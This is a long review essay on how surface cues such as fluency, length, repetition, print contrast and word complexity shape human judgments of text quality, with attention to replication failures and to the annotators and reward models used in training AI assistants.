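# Processing fluency, length and apparent effort as cues in human judgments of text quality

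## Why do people judge a text by its surface?

Research on judgments of text quality examines how readers decide whether writing is correct, thoughtful or competent, and which features of the text sway them. Psychologists have run experiments on essays, advertisements, exam answers and factual statements. The research now also interests developers of AI chat assistants, who pay people to compare answers and then train the assistants on their choices.

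Five features recur in the experiments: how easily the text reads, how long it is, how many points it makes, how tidy it looks, and how much work seems to have gone into it. A text can be wrong with these features or correct without them, but readers still rely on them, mostly because judging quality directly takes much more effort. To find out whether two pages on drug interactions are correct, a reader must either know pharmacology or look up every claim, whereas the length is visible at a glance. Depth and competence are even harder to judge, because recognizing an expert treatment often requires some expertise.

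A *cue* is a feature that people use to guess a quality they can't easily observe. People use cues for much more than judging texts. In *A general model of fluency effects in judgment and decision making*, Unkelbach and Greifeneder give the example of intelligence, which nobody can see or hear, so people judge it by school grades and test scores, which track it imperfectly.

### The lens model

Psychologists usually describe this situation with the *lens model*, which Egon Brunswik developed to study visual perception. He partly borrowed the idea from his colleague Fritz Heider, who introduced it first, as Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Brunswik's Lens Model*. Brunswik's student Kenneth Hammond later applied it to judgments about people, as Dhami and Mumpower (2018) recount in *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making*.

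In the diagram, the hidden quality is on the left, the judgment is on the right, and the cues are in a column between them, where the glass of a lens would be. The line between the hidden quality and each cue stands for *cue validity*, which is how well that cue tracks the quality in a given set of texts. The line between each cue and the judgment stands for the weight that a particular judge gives the cue. Judges do well when their weights match the validities. The cues are also correlated with one another, which makes it hard for researchers to separate their effects. Long answers tend to have more headings, so a reader who appears to reward headings may really be rewarding length.

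Hammond's 1955 study illustrates the model. Ten clinical psychologists estimated the IQ of 78 patients from four scores on the Rorschach inkblot test. The typical clinician's estimates correlated with the patients' results on a standard IQ test at 0.47, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. If both sets of numbers follow a bell curve, a clinician at that level puts two patients in the right order about 66 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance.

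Accuracy of this kind breaks down into parts. Leaving aside a correction for patterns that a simple weighted sum of the cues misses, the lens model equation reads

$$r_a = G \times R_e \times R_s$$

Here $r_a$ is the judge's accuracy, $G$ is how closely the judge's weights match the true ones, $R_e$ is how well the cues can predict the hidden quality, and $R_s$ is how consistently the judge applies their weights across cases. *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) pooled 259 judgment tasks from 78 papers, covering almost 320,000 judgments. The three factors averaged 0.81, 0.79 and 0.80. Because they multiply, average accuracy was lower than any of them, at 0.55.

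In that analysis, matching was worse when the task offered more than three cues (0.71, against 0.88 with two or three), and a page of prose offers dozens. A formula that applied each judge's own weights consistently would have reached 0.64, so the judges lost some accuracy by treating similar cases differently.

### What happens when writers learn the rule

Validity is simpler to measure for choices between two options. *The Robust Beauty of Ordinary Information* (Katsikopoulos, Schooler and Hertwig, 2010) defines it as $R/(R+W)$, where $R$ and $W$ are the numbers of pairs in which the cue points to the right and the wrong option. In *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996) calculated the validity of having a top-league soccer team as a cue to population among the 83 largest German cities. When only one of two cities had a team, that city was the larger in 87%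 of pairs.

Length can help a rater choose between two answers to the same question, just as the soccer team helped with the cities. If the longer answer is better in 70 of 100 pairs, a rater who always picks it is right 70 times without reading either answer. (The 70 is invented, but researchers have measured the real link between length and quality for several kinds of text.) Careful reading is worth the trouble only if it leads to more than 70 correct choices, and on a hard technical question a tired layperson may well not do better.

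Once writers learn that raters favor longer answers, they start to pad. Suppose padding scrambles the lengths in 50 of 100 pairs, so that the longer answer is better only half the time. A rater who picks the longer answer now gets 25 of those 50 right and 35 of the other 50, for a total of 60 instead of 70. If padding scrambles every pair, the total falls to 50, which is no better than chance. It can fall further if mainly weaker writers pad. For example, if their answers become the longer ones in 30 of the 70 pairs where the better answer used to be longer, the rater gets only 40 right.

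How well a surface cue predicts quality depends on the set of texts and the time, so it can become less reliable even when the rater judges the same way as before. A rater who never learns which answer was correct has no way to notice the change. Karelaia and Hogarth found that the feedback that helped judges most was information about how the cues relate to the outcome, which most readers never receive.

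### Heuristics, fluency and error

"Pick the longer one" is a *heuristic*, a simple rule that replaces full evaluation. Gigerenzer and Gaissmaier (2011), in *Heuristic decision making*, define heuristics as mental processes that ignore part of the information. They argue that how well a heuristic works must be tested in a given environment, and they disagree with the older view in psychology that heuristics save effort but lead to mistakes.

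Simple rules have done better in tests than one might guess. One rule, Take The Best, goes through the cues in order of validity, chooses between two options using the first cue that separates them, and ignores the rest. Katsikopoulos and colleagues summarize a contest across 20 data sets from biology, economics and other fields, in which Take The Best predicted 71% of new pairs correctly with only yes-or-no cues and 76% with the full numbers. Multiple regression, the standard statistical method for weighing all the cues together, scored 68% and 76%.

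These results apply only partly to text, because writers choose length and layout with readers in mind, while German cities did not found soccer teams to influence quiz contestants' estimates of their size.

One of the most studied cues is *processing fluency*, the felt ease with which a person takes in information. Ease that comes from physical legibility, such as a clear font or strong contrast, is called *perceptual fluency*, and felt difficulty is called *disfluency*. Unkelbach and Greifeneder treat fluency as a cue in Brunswik's sense and argue that it affects a judgment only after three steps. The reader must notice the ease or difficulty, attribute it to the thing being judged, and decide what it means. For example, a person struggling with a handwritten letter notices the strain, blames the writer rather than the dim lamp, and concludes that the writer's thinking is muddled. If any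 step is missing, the effect should disappear. People notice ease mainly when it differs from what they expected or from what they were reading just before.

Using a cue is therefore different from making an error. The rater in the example who picked the longer answer was wrong in 30 pairs but still had a sensible policy. Unkelbach and Greifeneder use the word *bias* only when the weight a person gives a cue does not match its validity. Readers can give cues far too much weight. *Beauty Is Human* (2026), a study of how people judge AI-made art, describes work by Jakesch and colleagues on short self-descriptions, some of them written by AI. Readers took first-person pronouns and mentions of family as signs of a human author. These were poor signs, but readers relied on them so consistently that a writer could exploit the habit.

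How much weight people put on cues also depends on how much they care. Persuasion researchers describe this difference as two routes to changing someone's mind, one through the arguments and one through the cues.

### Annotation

*Annotators* are people paid to rate AI answers. In the most common task, an annotator reads a question and picks the better of two answers shown side by side, a choice called a *pairwise preference*. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the basic method in three steps: train a language model to follow instructions, collect human preferences and train a second model (the *reward model*) to predict them, then adjust the first model so that its answers get high scores from the second.

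The number of people judging can be small. OpenAI used about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, its influential 2022 system, and screened them partly for agreement with its own researchers, according to *Decoding Alignment* (2025). Companies also collect choices from ordinary users, whom they can't supervise like hired staff. *Users as Annotators* (2025) accounts for casual users who pick between a stronger and a weaker model more or less at random. Other studies use ratings instead of pairs. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) applied the lens model to data in which 1,396 people scored up to four answers to the same prompt from 1 to 100.

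Annotation guidelines are often meant to keep surface features from influencing judgments. The annotators in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) did not know which system had produced which answer, and their guidelines told them to judge content, not presentation. Under the rule in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026), length, fluency and formatting count only when two answers tie on correctness and a second criterion. Both rules work only if people can set a cue aside when told to, which is an empirical question.

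Annotators are also inconsistent with themselves, as one would expect from the $R_s$ term in the lens model equation. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten annotators judged the same pairs again after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. The researchers excluded choices first marked as only "slightly better" from their later tests because agreement on them was so low.

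The usual reward model uses a formula called Bradley–Terry. Each answer gets a score $s$, and the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between the scores:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

A score gap of 0.85 corresponds to a 70% chance that an annotator picks the higher-scoring answer. So if annotators pick the longer answer in 70 of 100 pairs that are otherwise equal, training will push its score about 0.85 above the shorter one's. The data record only which answer an annotator chose, not whether they checked it carefully or glanced at it. For this reason, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against treating preferences as ground truth, since an annotator may reward a confident answer that is wrong.

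### How to read the experiments

An experiment on surface cues typically changes one feature, such as the font, and compares ratings between groups. The *effect size* is how large the difference is. Many studies report it as $d$, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much people's scores vary. With bell-shaped scores, a $d$ of 0.5 means that a random member of the higher group outscores a random member of the lower one about 64 times in 100, and a $d$ of 0.2 means about 56 times. Other studies report a correlation, $r$, between two measures. With bell-shaped scores, an $r$ of 0.25 means that, in a random pair, the one that is higher on the first measure is also higher on the second about 58 times in 100, and an $r$ of 0.10 means about 53 times. A result is *statistically significant*, by the usual convention, if chance alone would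 produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time, but significance is a poor guide to the size of an effect.

*Mediation* is a claim about the path an effect takes, for example that a clear font raises trust because it makes the text feel easier to read. Researchers often test this by measuring both ease and trust and checking statistically whether ease accounts for the font's effect on trust. This test is weak because the experimenter randomly assigned the font but not the feeling of ease, so readers who liked the text for some other reason may report both more ease and more trust. The evidence is better if researchers intervene on the path, for example by telling readers that a faulty printer made the text hard to read, and the effect then disappears.

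Small studies from before about 2012 call for particular caution. With 20 people in each of two groups, a difference is significant only if $d$ is at least 0.64. If the true effect is 0.2, only about one such study in ten will find a significant difference, and any that finds one in the right direction will overstate the effect at least threefold. If journals publish only the significant results, the literature fills up with large effects. In a *preregistered replication*, researchers repeat an earlier study after publicly fixing the method and analysis, which guards against this problem by preventing them from choosing whichever analysis happens to work. Such replications became common in psychology only after about 2012.

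In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a large group of researchers, reported that 36% of the experiments it repeated gave significant results again, with effects half as large on average. The psychologist Wixted objects that these two figures mean little without a formal model of what the original literature contained. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo, Daley and colleagues, 2026) is harder to dismiss. The team repeated 274 positive findings from 164 papers, mostly with samples large enough to be nearly certain of detecting an effect of the original size. The median correlation fell from 0.25 to 0.10. The replication rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8% across thirteen definitions of success, with a median of 49.3%.

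A failed replication does not prove that the original finding was false. Replication Index, a website on the credibility of research, notes that a replication rate near 50% could also arise if most of the original studies found the right direction but selective publication inflated their effect sizes. The direction reported by an old, small, unreplicated study is therefore a reasonable guess, but the published effect size is probably too large. A recent publication date doesn't guarantee that a finding will replicate, since the papers that Tyner and colleagues tested appeared between 2009 and 2018.

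## Does text that is easier to read seem truer, and its author more able?

People believe a claim more readily when they have encountered it before. Well over a hundred studies have shown this, and the effect survives a correction for publication bias. The evidence that legible print makes a claim seem truer is much weaker, and the evidence that plain words make a writer seem more intelligent comes largely from one 2006 paper. Researchers have often explained all three effects with one theory, that readers treat the ease of reading as information about the text.

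### How ease becomes a judgment

Unkelbach and Greifeneder's three steps (noticing the ease, attributing it to the text, deciding what it means) do not explain why people take ease as a sign of truth in particular. Brashier and Marsh (2020), in *Judging Truth*, argue that people learn the link from experience. Argentina has only one capital, but a mistaken person could name any of several other cities. People therefore hear Buenos Aires named as the capital more often than Lima or La Paz, and what they hear often is easy to take in.

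Familiarity can be a sign of truth even where errors are common. Suppose 60 of every 100 people name a country's capital correctly, and the other 40 split evenly among four wrong cities. Someone who hears all 100 answers hears the right one 60 times and each wrong one 10 times, so the most familiar answer is correct. Familiarity misleads when people all make the same mistake. Many people have heard that Einstein failed math, which is false, and probably far fewer have heard that he excelled at it.

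People can also learn to associate ease of reading with falsehood. *Truth is in the mind, but beauty is in the eye* (Vogel, Silva and colleagues, 2020) describes a 2007 experiment in which Unkelbach trained participants on clearly printed statements that were false and faint ones that were true. Participants then rated repeated statements as less likely to be true than new ones, the reverse of the usual pattern.

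Readers also interpret ease differently depending on the question they are answering. A reader wondering whether they have seen a text before may take ease as a sign that they have, while a reader judging the author may take it as a sign of clear thinking.

In theory, readers stop relying on ease once they see that something else caused it, which psychologists call *discounting*. Oppenheimer (2006), in *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*, describes his earlier experiments on surnames. People usually judge how common a surname is by how easily it comes to mind. When a name came to mind easily for an obvious reason, such as a celebrity who has it, they stopped relying on that ease and even overcorrected, tending to rate the easy name as the rarer one.

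People don't discount fluency in every kind of judgment, though. According to Brashier and Marsh, participants in truth experiments can pick out the statements they saw earlier with more than 90% accuracy, yet they still rate those statements as truer, even after the experimenter has explained the effect to them.

### Repeated claims

In the standard experiment, participants read a list of obscure statements and later rate the truth of statements in a second list, which mixes some of the old ones with new ones. Hasher and colleagues ran the first such study in 1977, using claims such as "Divorce is only found in technically advanced societies". Repeated claims seemed truer than new ones, and psychologists now call this the *illusory truth effect*.

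The first meta-analysis, *The truth about the truth* (Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues, 2010), pooled 51 studies and measured the effect in two ways. Truth ratings of the same statement rose by $d$ = 0.39 on average from the first encounter to the second. Repeated statements scored about 0.50 higher than new statements in the same test.

These figures probably overstate the effect. In a recent review, 96% of studies on the topic reported significant results, which would be unlikely if researchers also published their null results. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, gathered 182 studies with 31,184 participants and found that small studies reported larger effects, a common sign of selective publication. After correcting for this, they estimated $g$ = 0.37, where $g$ is $d$ adjusted for small samples. At that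 size, a random rating of a repeated statement would be higher than a random rating of a new one about 60% of the time.

The drop from 0.50 to 0.37 is small compared with the drop in the typical psychology finding when Tyner and colleagues repeated it, but a statistical correction is a weaker test than a new experiment. Ye and colleagues rated only 43 of the 182 studies as having a low risk of bias, mostly because the others were not preregistered. The low-risk studies did not report significantly smaller effects than the others.

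The size of the effect depends on what people do when they first see a statement. It was 0.47 when they passively read the statement and 0.42 when they did something unrelated, such as rating how interesting it was. When they judged whether it was true, the effect was 0.10, and the confidence interval included zero. This reduction seems to wear off after about two days.

News headlines gave a smaller effect (0.17) than trivia (0.41). Brashier and Marsh cite unpublished work in which leaving out the customary warning that some statements might be false doubled the effect. But across the studies that Ye and colleagues pooled, the effect was 0.44 when people got no warning at first reading and 0.34 when they did, a difference that could be due to chance.

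Reviewers disagree about whether repetition makes far-fetched claims seem truer. Bowes and Fazio (2026), in *Does repetition increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia statements?*, list highly implausible statements among those that repetition makes seem truer, along with statements that contradict what participants already know. Ye and colleagues note that the effect has not appeared reliably for extremely implausible statements.

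Repeating a statement in different words also makes it seem truer. In the pooled data, paraphrases had at least as large an effect as exact repeats, though only 16 of the 366 estimates came from paraphrases. So the effect can't come only from the ease of recognizing a familiar string of letters, which bears on whether clear print should have the same effect.

### Clear print

The best-known test of how print affects perceived truth is Reber and Schwarz's *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth* (1999). They showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements of the form "Osorno is in Chile" on a white screen. Some were in blue or red, which are easy to read on white, and others were in green, yellow or light blue, which are harder. Participants judged the harder-to-read statements true about as often as expected by chance, and the easier ones more often than chance. The difference was small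 ($d$ = 0.13), but Reber and Schwarz concluded that ease of reading affects perceived truth even when statements are not repeated.

In 2008 Hansen, Dechêne and Wänke refined the claim, reporting that contrast affects how true a statement seems when the contrast changes unexpectedly. A clear statement after a run of faint ones should therefore seem especially true.

In *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, Aktepe and Heck (2025) repeated the design in two online studies, one of them preregistered, and found no support for the refinement. Participants read the high-contrast statements faster, so the colors did make reading easier, but neither contrast nor sudden changes in it affected the truth ratings. After pooling their results with the published studies, they concluded that the contrast effect may be less robust than researchers had thought.

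I don't think this shows that the effect is exactly zero. Vogel and colleagues found that higher contrast raised truth ratings in both of their experiments, by at most a quarter of a point on a six-point scale. To get that effect, they used text so faint that its contrast ratio with the background was below 1.5. Few published texts are anywhere near that faint. Black on white has a ratio of 21, and web accessibility guidelines set a minimum of 4.5 for ordinary text.

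The evidence for repetition is much better than the evidence for contrast. The effect of repetition is larger and remains after correction for publication bias. The effect of contrast is small, and two recent studies failed to find it.

Wording effects on truth can also shrink when re-examined. In 2010 Hansen and Wänke reported that people find a trivia statement more believable with a concrete verb ("The poet C. Dickens wrote the play Miss Sara Sampson") than with an abstract one ("The play Miss Sara Sampson is by the poet C. Dickens"). They proposed that a concrete verb calls up a vivid, checkable image, so the finding is related to fluency effects but does not test them directly.

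Henderson, Vallée-Tourangeau and Simons repeated the experiment in *The Effect of Concrete Wording on Truth Judgements*, a registered report, meaning that a journal reviewed the plan before they collected data. The original study found an effect of 0.48 with 46 participants, measured as the average difference within a person divided by the standard deviation of those differences. Henderson and colleagues found effects of 0.08 with 246 students in classrooms and 0.11 with 220 people online. Neither result was significant, and both ruled out an effect even half as large as the original.

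### Long words and the writer's intelligence

Oppenheimer asked 110 Stanford undergraduates whether they had ever used complicated language to make an academic essay sound more valid or intelligent, and 86.4% said yes. Word length does have some validity as a cue to ability, since Pennebaker and King found in 1999 that students who used more long words in class assignments also had higher SAT scores and exam grades. Oppenheimer's five experiments tested how readers respond to it.

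In Oppenheimer's first experiment, 71 students each read an excerpt from one of six personal statements for graduate study in English. Some read the original. Others read a version in which Oppenheimer had replaced every noun, verb and adjective, or every third one, with its longest entry in the Microsoft Word thesaurus. Students decided whether to admit the applicant and rated their confidence from 1 to 7, which gave a scale from −7 (certain rejection) to 7 (certain admission). The average was 0.67 for the originals, −0.17 for the essays with every third such word replaced and −2.1 for those with all of them replaced.

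The statistics behind these averages are weaker than the paper suggests. Oppenheimer reports $F(2,70) = 2.46$ with $p$ below 0.05. The $F$ statistic compares the variation between groups with the variation within them, and with these degrees of freedom the correct value can be worked out by hand:

$$p = \left(1 + \frac{2 \times 2.46}{70}\right)^{-35} \approx 0.09$$

That is not significant by the usual convention. However, the test ignores the order of the three versions, and Oppenheimer predicted that more inflation would lower ratings. He also reports a correlation of −0.24 between the amount of inflation and the rating ($p$ ≈ 0.04). The result is therefore borderline and depends on the choice of test.

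Swapping words by rule may also have produced bad prose, in which case readers were right to mark it down. For the second experiment Oppenheimer therefore used two published translations of the opening paragraph of Descartes's fourth *Meditation*, one more complex than the other. He told half of the 39 readers that Descartes was the author. Those readers rated the author's intelligence at 6.5 out of 7 for the simple translation and 5.6 for the complex one. The other readers' ratings were 4.7 and 4.0. Descartes's name raised ratings about twice as much as the simpler wording did. The paper again reports $p$ below 0.05 for the effect of wording, but $F(1,39) = 3.65$ corresponds to about 0.06. The simpler translation may also have been rated higher because its translator was better.

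The third experiment tests the bad-prose objection more directly by reversing the substitution. Oppenheimer took the wordiest of 25 sociology dissertation abstracts and replaced every word of nine or more letters with its second-shortest thesaurus entry. The 85 students rated the author's intelligence higher for the simplified version, at 4.80 against 4.26 ($d$ = 0.44, $p$ almost exactly 0.05), whereas it should have scored lower if mechanical substitution spoils a text. I find this the most convincing of the five experiments, though it tested only one abstract.

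In the fourth experiment, only the font changed. Fifty-one students read the best essay from the first experiment in either Times New Roman or an italic version of Juice ITC, a decorative font that is hard to read. They rated the author's intelligence at 4.50 in Times New Roman and 4.04 in Juice ITC. The $p$ is just under 0.05 in a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction, and about 0.10 in a two-sided test.

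The last experiment tested whether readers discount difficulty when its cause is obvious. Oppenheimer waited until the department's printer was low on toner, then printed an essay that came out faint and streaky. The 27 students over-corrected. Those with the faint copy gave the applicant 2.0 on the admission scale, against −1.8 for those with the clean copy, and rated the author's intelligence a full point higher. Both effects are large ($d$ = 0.86 and 1.09), but with 27 people only a $d$ of about 0.8 or more could have been significant, so the true effect is probably much smaller.

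The font and toner experiments are hard to reconcile. Oppenheimer also printed the instructions in the difficult font so that readers would blame the experimenter for it rather than the applicant, and the five participants he interviewed did. If people discount difficulty when they know its cause, the readers should have ignored it, as the toner readers did. Oppenheimer could plausibly reply that readers knew who chose the font but didn't notice that it was slowing them down, whereas bad toner is hard to miss. But he doesn't specify how obvious a cause must be before people discount it. Until that is specified, fluency theory can accommodate a lower rating, a higher rating or no change.

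Evidence that long words lowered ratings because they made the text harder to read is also mixed. Oppenheimer tested whether readers' reports of difficulty accounted for the effect. They did so significantly in the first experiment but not in the second or third.

All four experiments that predicted a penalty for difficulty found effects in that direction, with two-sided $p$ values between 0.05 and 0.10. If the true effects were as large as the observed ones, each experiment had only a slightly better than even chance of passing a one-sided test, and all four would pass about one time in ten. Either Oppenheimer was somewhat lucky, or there were other studies or analyses that the paper does not report.

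A direct replication would settle this easily, but nobody appears to have published one. The closest recent evidence points the other way. In *From complexity to clarity*, Markowitz (2024) ran two preregistered experiments with summaries of papers from the journal PNAS. Some were the researchers' own summaries for a general audience, and others were simpler versions that the AI model GPT-4 had written from the abstracts. Readers rated the scientists behind the simpler summaries as slightly less intelligent, at 5.00 against 5.15 out of 7 among 274 people and 5.07 against 5.24 among 250. In the first experiment, readers also rated these scientists as more credible and trustworthy, but the second did not confirm either difference. Readers understood the simpler summaries better.

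The two sets of summaries differ in much more than word length, so this isn't a replication of Oppenheimer. Both findings may hold because readers see technical vocabulary in a scientific summary as expertise, but a thesaurus word in a personal statement as showing off. Oppenheimer warned that his findings concern needless complexity, that all his readers were Stanford students, and that specialists might take missing jargon as the mark of an outsider. The safest conclusion is that needlessly long words probably do not help an author. Whether simplifying a text makes its author look more able depends on what readers expect from that kind of writing.

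### One kind of ease or several?

In 2004 Schwarz argued that anything that makes processing easier should have the same effect on judgment, and Alter and Oppenheimer took the same view in a 2009 review. The view is appealing because very different manipulations seemed to push truth ratings in the same direction. Besides repetition and contrast, Brashier and Marsh cite rhyme. People find "What sobriety conceals, alcohol reveals" more apt than the same saying ending in "unmasks". Unkelbach's reversal experiment also supports the view, because participants learned their new rule from contrast and then applied it to repetition.

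Vogel and colleagues ran a sharper test by varying two sources of ease at once, repetition and clear print. Participants first rated trivia statements for interest. They then saw new statements mixed with paraphrases of the earlier ones, in either clear or faint print, and judged either how true each one was or how pretty it looked. In the first experiment, 264 people each made only one kind of judgment. In the second, 102 people saw each statement for five seconds and learned which judgment to make only after it had disappeared, so they could not decide in advance to ignore the content or the print. The table shows how much each source of ease raised the average rating on a six-point scale.

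| Source of ease | Truth, first experiment | Truth, second experiment | Beauty, first experiment | Beauty, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated content | 0.43 | 0.82 | no effect | 0.16 |
| High contrast | 0.10 | 0.24 | 1.00 | 1.28 |

Contrast had the smaller effect on judgments of truth but by far the larger effect on judgments of beauty, so it was not just the weaker manipulation. This pattern is hard to reconcile with a single feeling of ease that affects every judgment equally. The beauty results are less informative than they look, though, since people may call text ugly simply for being faint, not because it feels hard to read.

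*The differential effects of fluency due to repetition (2015)* describes a similar split within truth judgments. Like Unkelbach's, its participants learned from contrast that easy-to-read statements tend to be false. When the statements then varied in both contrast and repetition, participants took high contrast as a sign of falsehood but still took repetition as a sign of truth.

Vogel and colleagues suggest that people use whichever cue seems most relevant and fall back on a less relevant one only when they have nothing better. This would explain why contrast affected truth in older studies that varied contrast alone. But Aktepe and Heck also varied contrast without repetition, and they found nothing. I think the view that different kinds of ease have different effects fits the evidence better, mainly because of the gap between repetition and contrast. Wänke and Undorf (2024), in *The Divided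 Tribes of Fluency*, add that researchers seem to mean different things by fluency, sometimes without realizing it. (Wänke also worked on the 2008 contrast study and on the experiments in the table, so this is partly a change of position by one of the field's own contributors.)

In 2017, Unkelbach and Rom proposed a more radical explanation, the *referential theory*, under which a statement seems true when its parts connect in memory in a consistent way. Repetition makes a claim seem truer by strengthening those connections, not by making the claim easier to process. The two accounts make different predictions for a statement that is easy to process but contradicts something the reader saw earlier. Unkelbach and Rom showed people a claim such as "Othello was the last opera of Verdi" and later "Falstaff was the last opera of Verdi". People processed the second claim faster but believed it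 less, as the referential theory predicts.

Brashier and Marsh cite an experiment with the opposite result. A week after reading that crocodiles sleep with their eyes open, people found the claim that crocodiles sleep with their eyes closed more believable than new statements. Perhaps by then they remembered only that they had read something about sleeping crocodiles.

Vogel and colleagues defend the fluency theory by arguing that response times mix the ease of seeing a sentence with the ease of grasping its meaning, and that only the ease of grasping meaning should affect judgments of truth. They describe this ease as how readily a statement fits what a person already knows. That is close to what Unkelbach and Rom mean by consistent connections in memory, so it is hard to design an experiment that would distinguish the two theories.

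## Does making text harder to read make people think harder?

If ease of reading leads people to trust a text, difficulty might lead them to examine it. In 2007 Alter, Oppenheimer, Epley and Eyre proposed that a feeling of difficulty works as an alarm, prompting people to stop relying on their first impression and reason carefully. Careful readers should also depend less on length, polish and other cues. In one of their four experiments, Alter and colleagues reported that people relied less on such cues when a persuasive message was in hard-to-read lettering.

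Later researchers have mostly failed to reproduce the finding that hard-to-read print makes people reason more carefully. If the effect were reliable, a company could get more careful ratings of AI answers by displaying them in hard-to-read print.

### Trick problems in faint print

The best-known of the four experiments used the Cognitive Reflection Test, three short problems that each have a tempting wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, and participants must find the price of the ball. The answer that comes to mind is 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20 (Mata, Ferreira and Sherman, 2013). The ball costs 5 cents and the bat $1.05. The arithmetic is easy, but it is hard to notice that the first answer needs checking.

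Alter and colleagues gave the test to 40 Princeton undergraduates at the student campus center. Half got the problems in black 12-point type and half in small, pale gray italics. The students with the faint print solved 2.45 of the three problems on average, against 1.90 for the others ($d$ = 0.71, $p$ = 0.03). Alter and colleagues proposed that students mistook the difficulty of reading for difficulty in the problems, and so thought harder. People who see the test as difficult do tend to score higher, but this may only be because good reasoners are better at spotting the trap.

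The result appeared in Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* and Malcolm Gladwell's *David and Goliath*. Researchers usually cited it without caveats, although each group in the study had only 20 people.

*Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (Meyer, Frederick and colleagues, 2015) pooled the original experiment with 16 replications, 13 of them new. Across 7,367 people, those who read clear print averaged 1.43 correct answers, and those who read hard-to-read print averaged 1.42. The confidence interval for the effect of hard-to-read print ran from 0.06 fewer correct answers to 0.05 more, so any benefit is probably less than a tenth of the original gain of 0.55. About 70% of the participants came from a single online experiment, but giving every experiment equal weight also showed no effect.

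Only the original experiment found a significant benefit from hard-to-read text. Meyer later learned of a second that did, run in a Dartmouth classroom. That made two significant results in 19 experiments, where chance alone would produce about one.

The gain in the original study came entirely from one of the three problems. Students had to work out how long 100 machines take to make 100 widgets if 5 machines take 5 minutes to make 5. The answer is 5 minutes, because each machine makes one widget in that time, but 100 is tempting. Sixteen of the 20 students with faint print got this right, compared with 4 of the 20 with clear print. On the bat-and-ball problem, the students with faint print did slightly worse.

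Meyer and colleagues attribute the result to an unlucky draw in the clear-print group, where only 20% solved the widget problem, compared with about half of the Princeton students in a sample of 300. If half of the clear-print group had solved it, the $p$ value would have been 0.36. But the unlucky draw explains only part of the gap, because the faint-print group's 80% was as far above the usual rate as the clear-print group's 20% was below it.

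Another possible cause is a difference in who agreed to take part. Meyer and colleagues point out that when researchers approach people in public places, faint print may put off the least motivated, leaving a more motivated group.

### Does it help people who are able to solve the problems?

In 2013 Alter, Oppenheimer and Epley replied to an early failed replication that extra thought can help only people who are able to find the answer. Meyer and colleagues agreed and tested this. In two of their experiments, participants first took the test as usual, then learned that the tempting answers were wrong and could try again. On the second try, 2,145 of the 5,325 people solved all three problems, so they had the ability. On their first try, these people had averaged 2.46 correct answers in clear print and 2.45 in hard-to-read print.

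The result was the same when able people were identified in other ways. Yale undergraduates scored 2.16 in clear print and 2.09 in hard-to-read print. The font made no difference at any level of performance on Raven's matrices, a pattern-completion test of general intelligence, and people with higher SAT math scores did not benefit more from hard-to-read print than others did. It also didn't matter whether people worked on paper or on a screen, whether they were in a lab, online or in public, or whether they had seen the problems before.

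Sirota, Theodoropoulou and Juanchich (2021), in *Disfluent fonts do not help people to solve math and non-math problems*, tested whether the font's effect depends on numeracy, or skill with numbers. In their experiment with 310 people, a hard-to-read font had no effect on how well people solved arithmetic problems, however numerate they were, or trick questions that need no math. Adding their data to the pool gave an effect of −0.01. They also calculated that the pooled data were about 150 times more likely if the font makes no difference than if it helps, a ratio called a *Bayes factor*.

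In a second experiment, with 311 people, Sirota and colleagues told participants to pay attention and reflect on the questions. Scores on the trick questions that need no math rose substantially, so extra thought can improve performance on this kind of problem, and the test can detect it. Faint print did not seem to produce that extra thought.

### Logic, false details and choices

Alter and colleagues' fourth experiment used syllogisms, in which people judge whether a conclusion follows from two statements. For example, "All bankers own suits, and some people who own suits are rich, so some bankers are rich" sounds right, but the conclusion does not follow. Forty-one students attempted six syllogisms, but the researchers analyzed only two because they considered the others too easy or too hard to show an effect. On those two, students given hard-to-read print were right 64% of the time,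 compared with 42% for students given clear print.

Klein, Vianello and colleagues (2018) repeated this experiment in *Many Labs 2*, a preregistered replication of 28 published findings. On the original researchers' advice, their main comparison included only participants who worked in English in a lab, because people online could zoom in on the text. Among these 2,580 people, those given hard-to-read print solved slightly fewer syllogisms on average (1.10 versus 1.13). The effect size was −0.03, compared with 0.64 in the original. The result was similar when they analyzed only the two original syllogisms, and when they included all 6,935 participants.

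Checking a text for errors is closer to what a rater does than solving puzzles is. In 2008 Song and Schwarz reported that hard-to-read print helped people notice the mistake in a question about how many animals of each kind Moses, rather than Noah, took on the Ark. Meyer and Frederick put the same question to 539 people waiting for Fourth of July fireworks in Boston. In clear print, 69% missed the mistake and answered "two", compared with 66% in hard-to-read print, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Unlike Song and Schwarz, they did not warn people to look out for faulty questions, so this was not an exact repeat.

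The most favorable recent evidence concerns the *framing effect*, the tendency to choose differently when the same outcomes are described as gains or as losses. In the classic scenario, people choose between a sure result and a gamble in fighting a disease. More of them take the sure option when the outcomes are described as lives saved than when they are described as deaths. Korn, Ries and colleagues (2017), in *A hard-to-read font reduces the framing effect in a large sample*, found no reliable influence of the font in two studies, with 158 and 271 people. They then found a small influence in a preregistered study with 732. In clear print, 68% took the sure option when the outcomes were described as lives saved and 36% when they were described as deaths, a gap of 32 points. In hard-to-read print the figures were 62% and 42%, a gap of 20 points.

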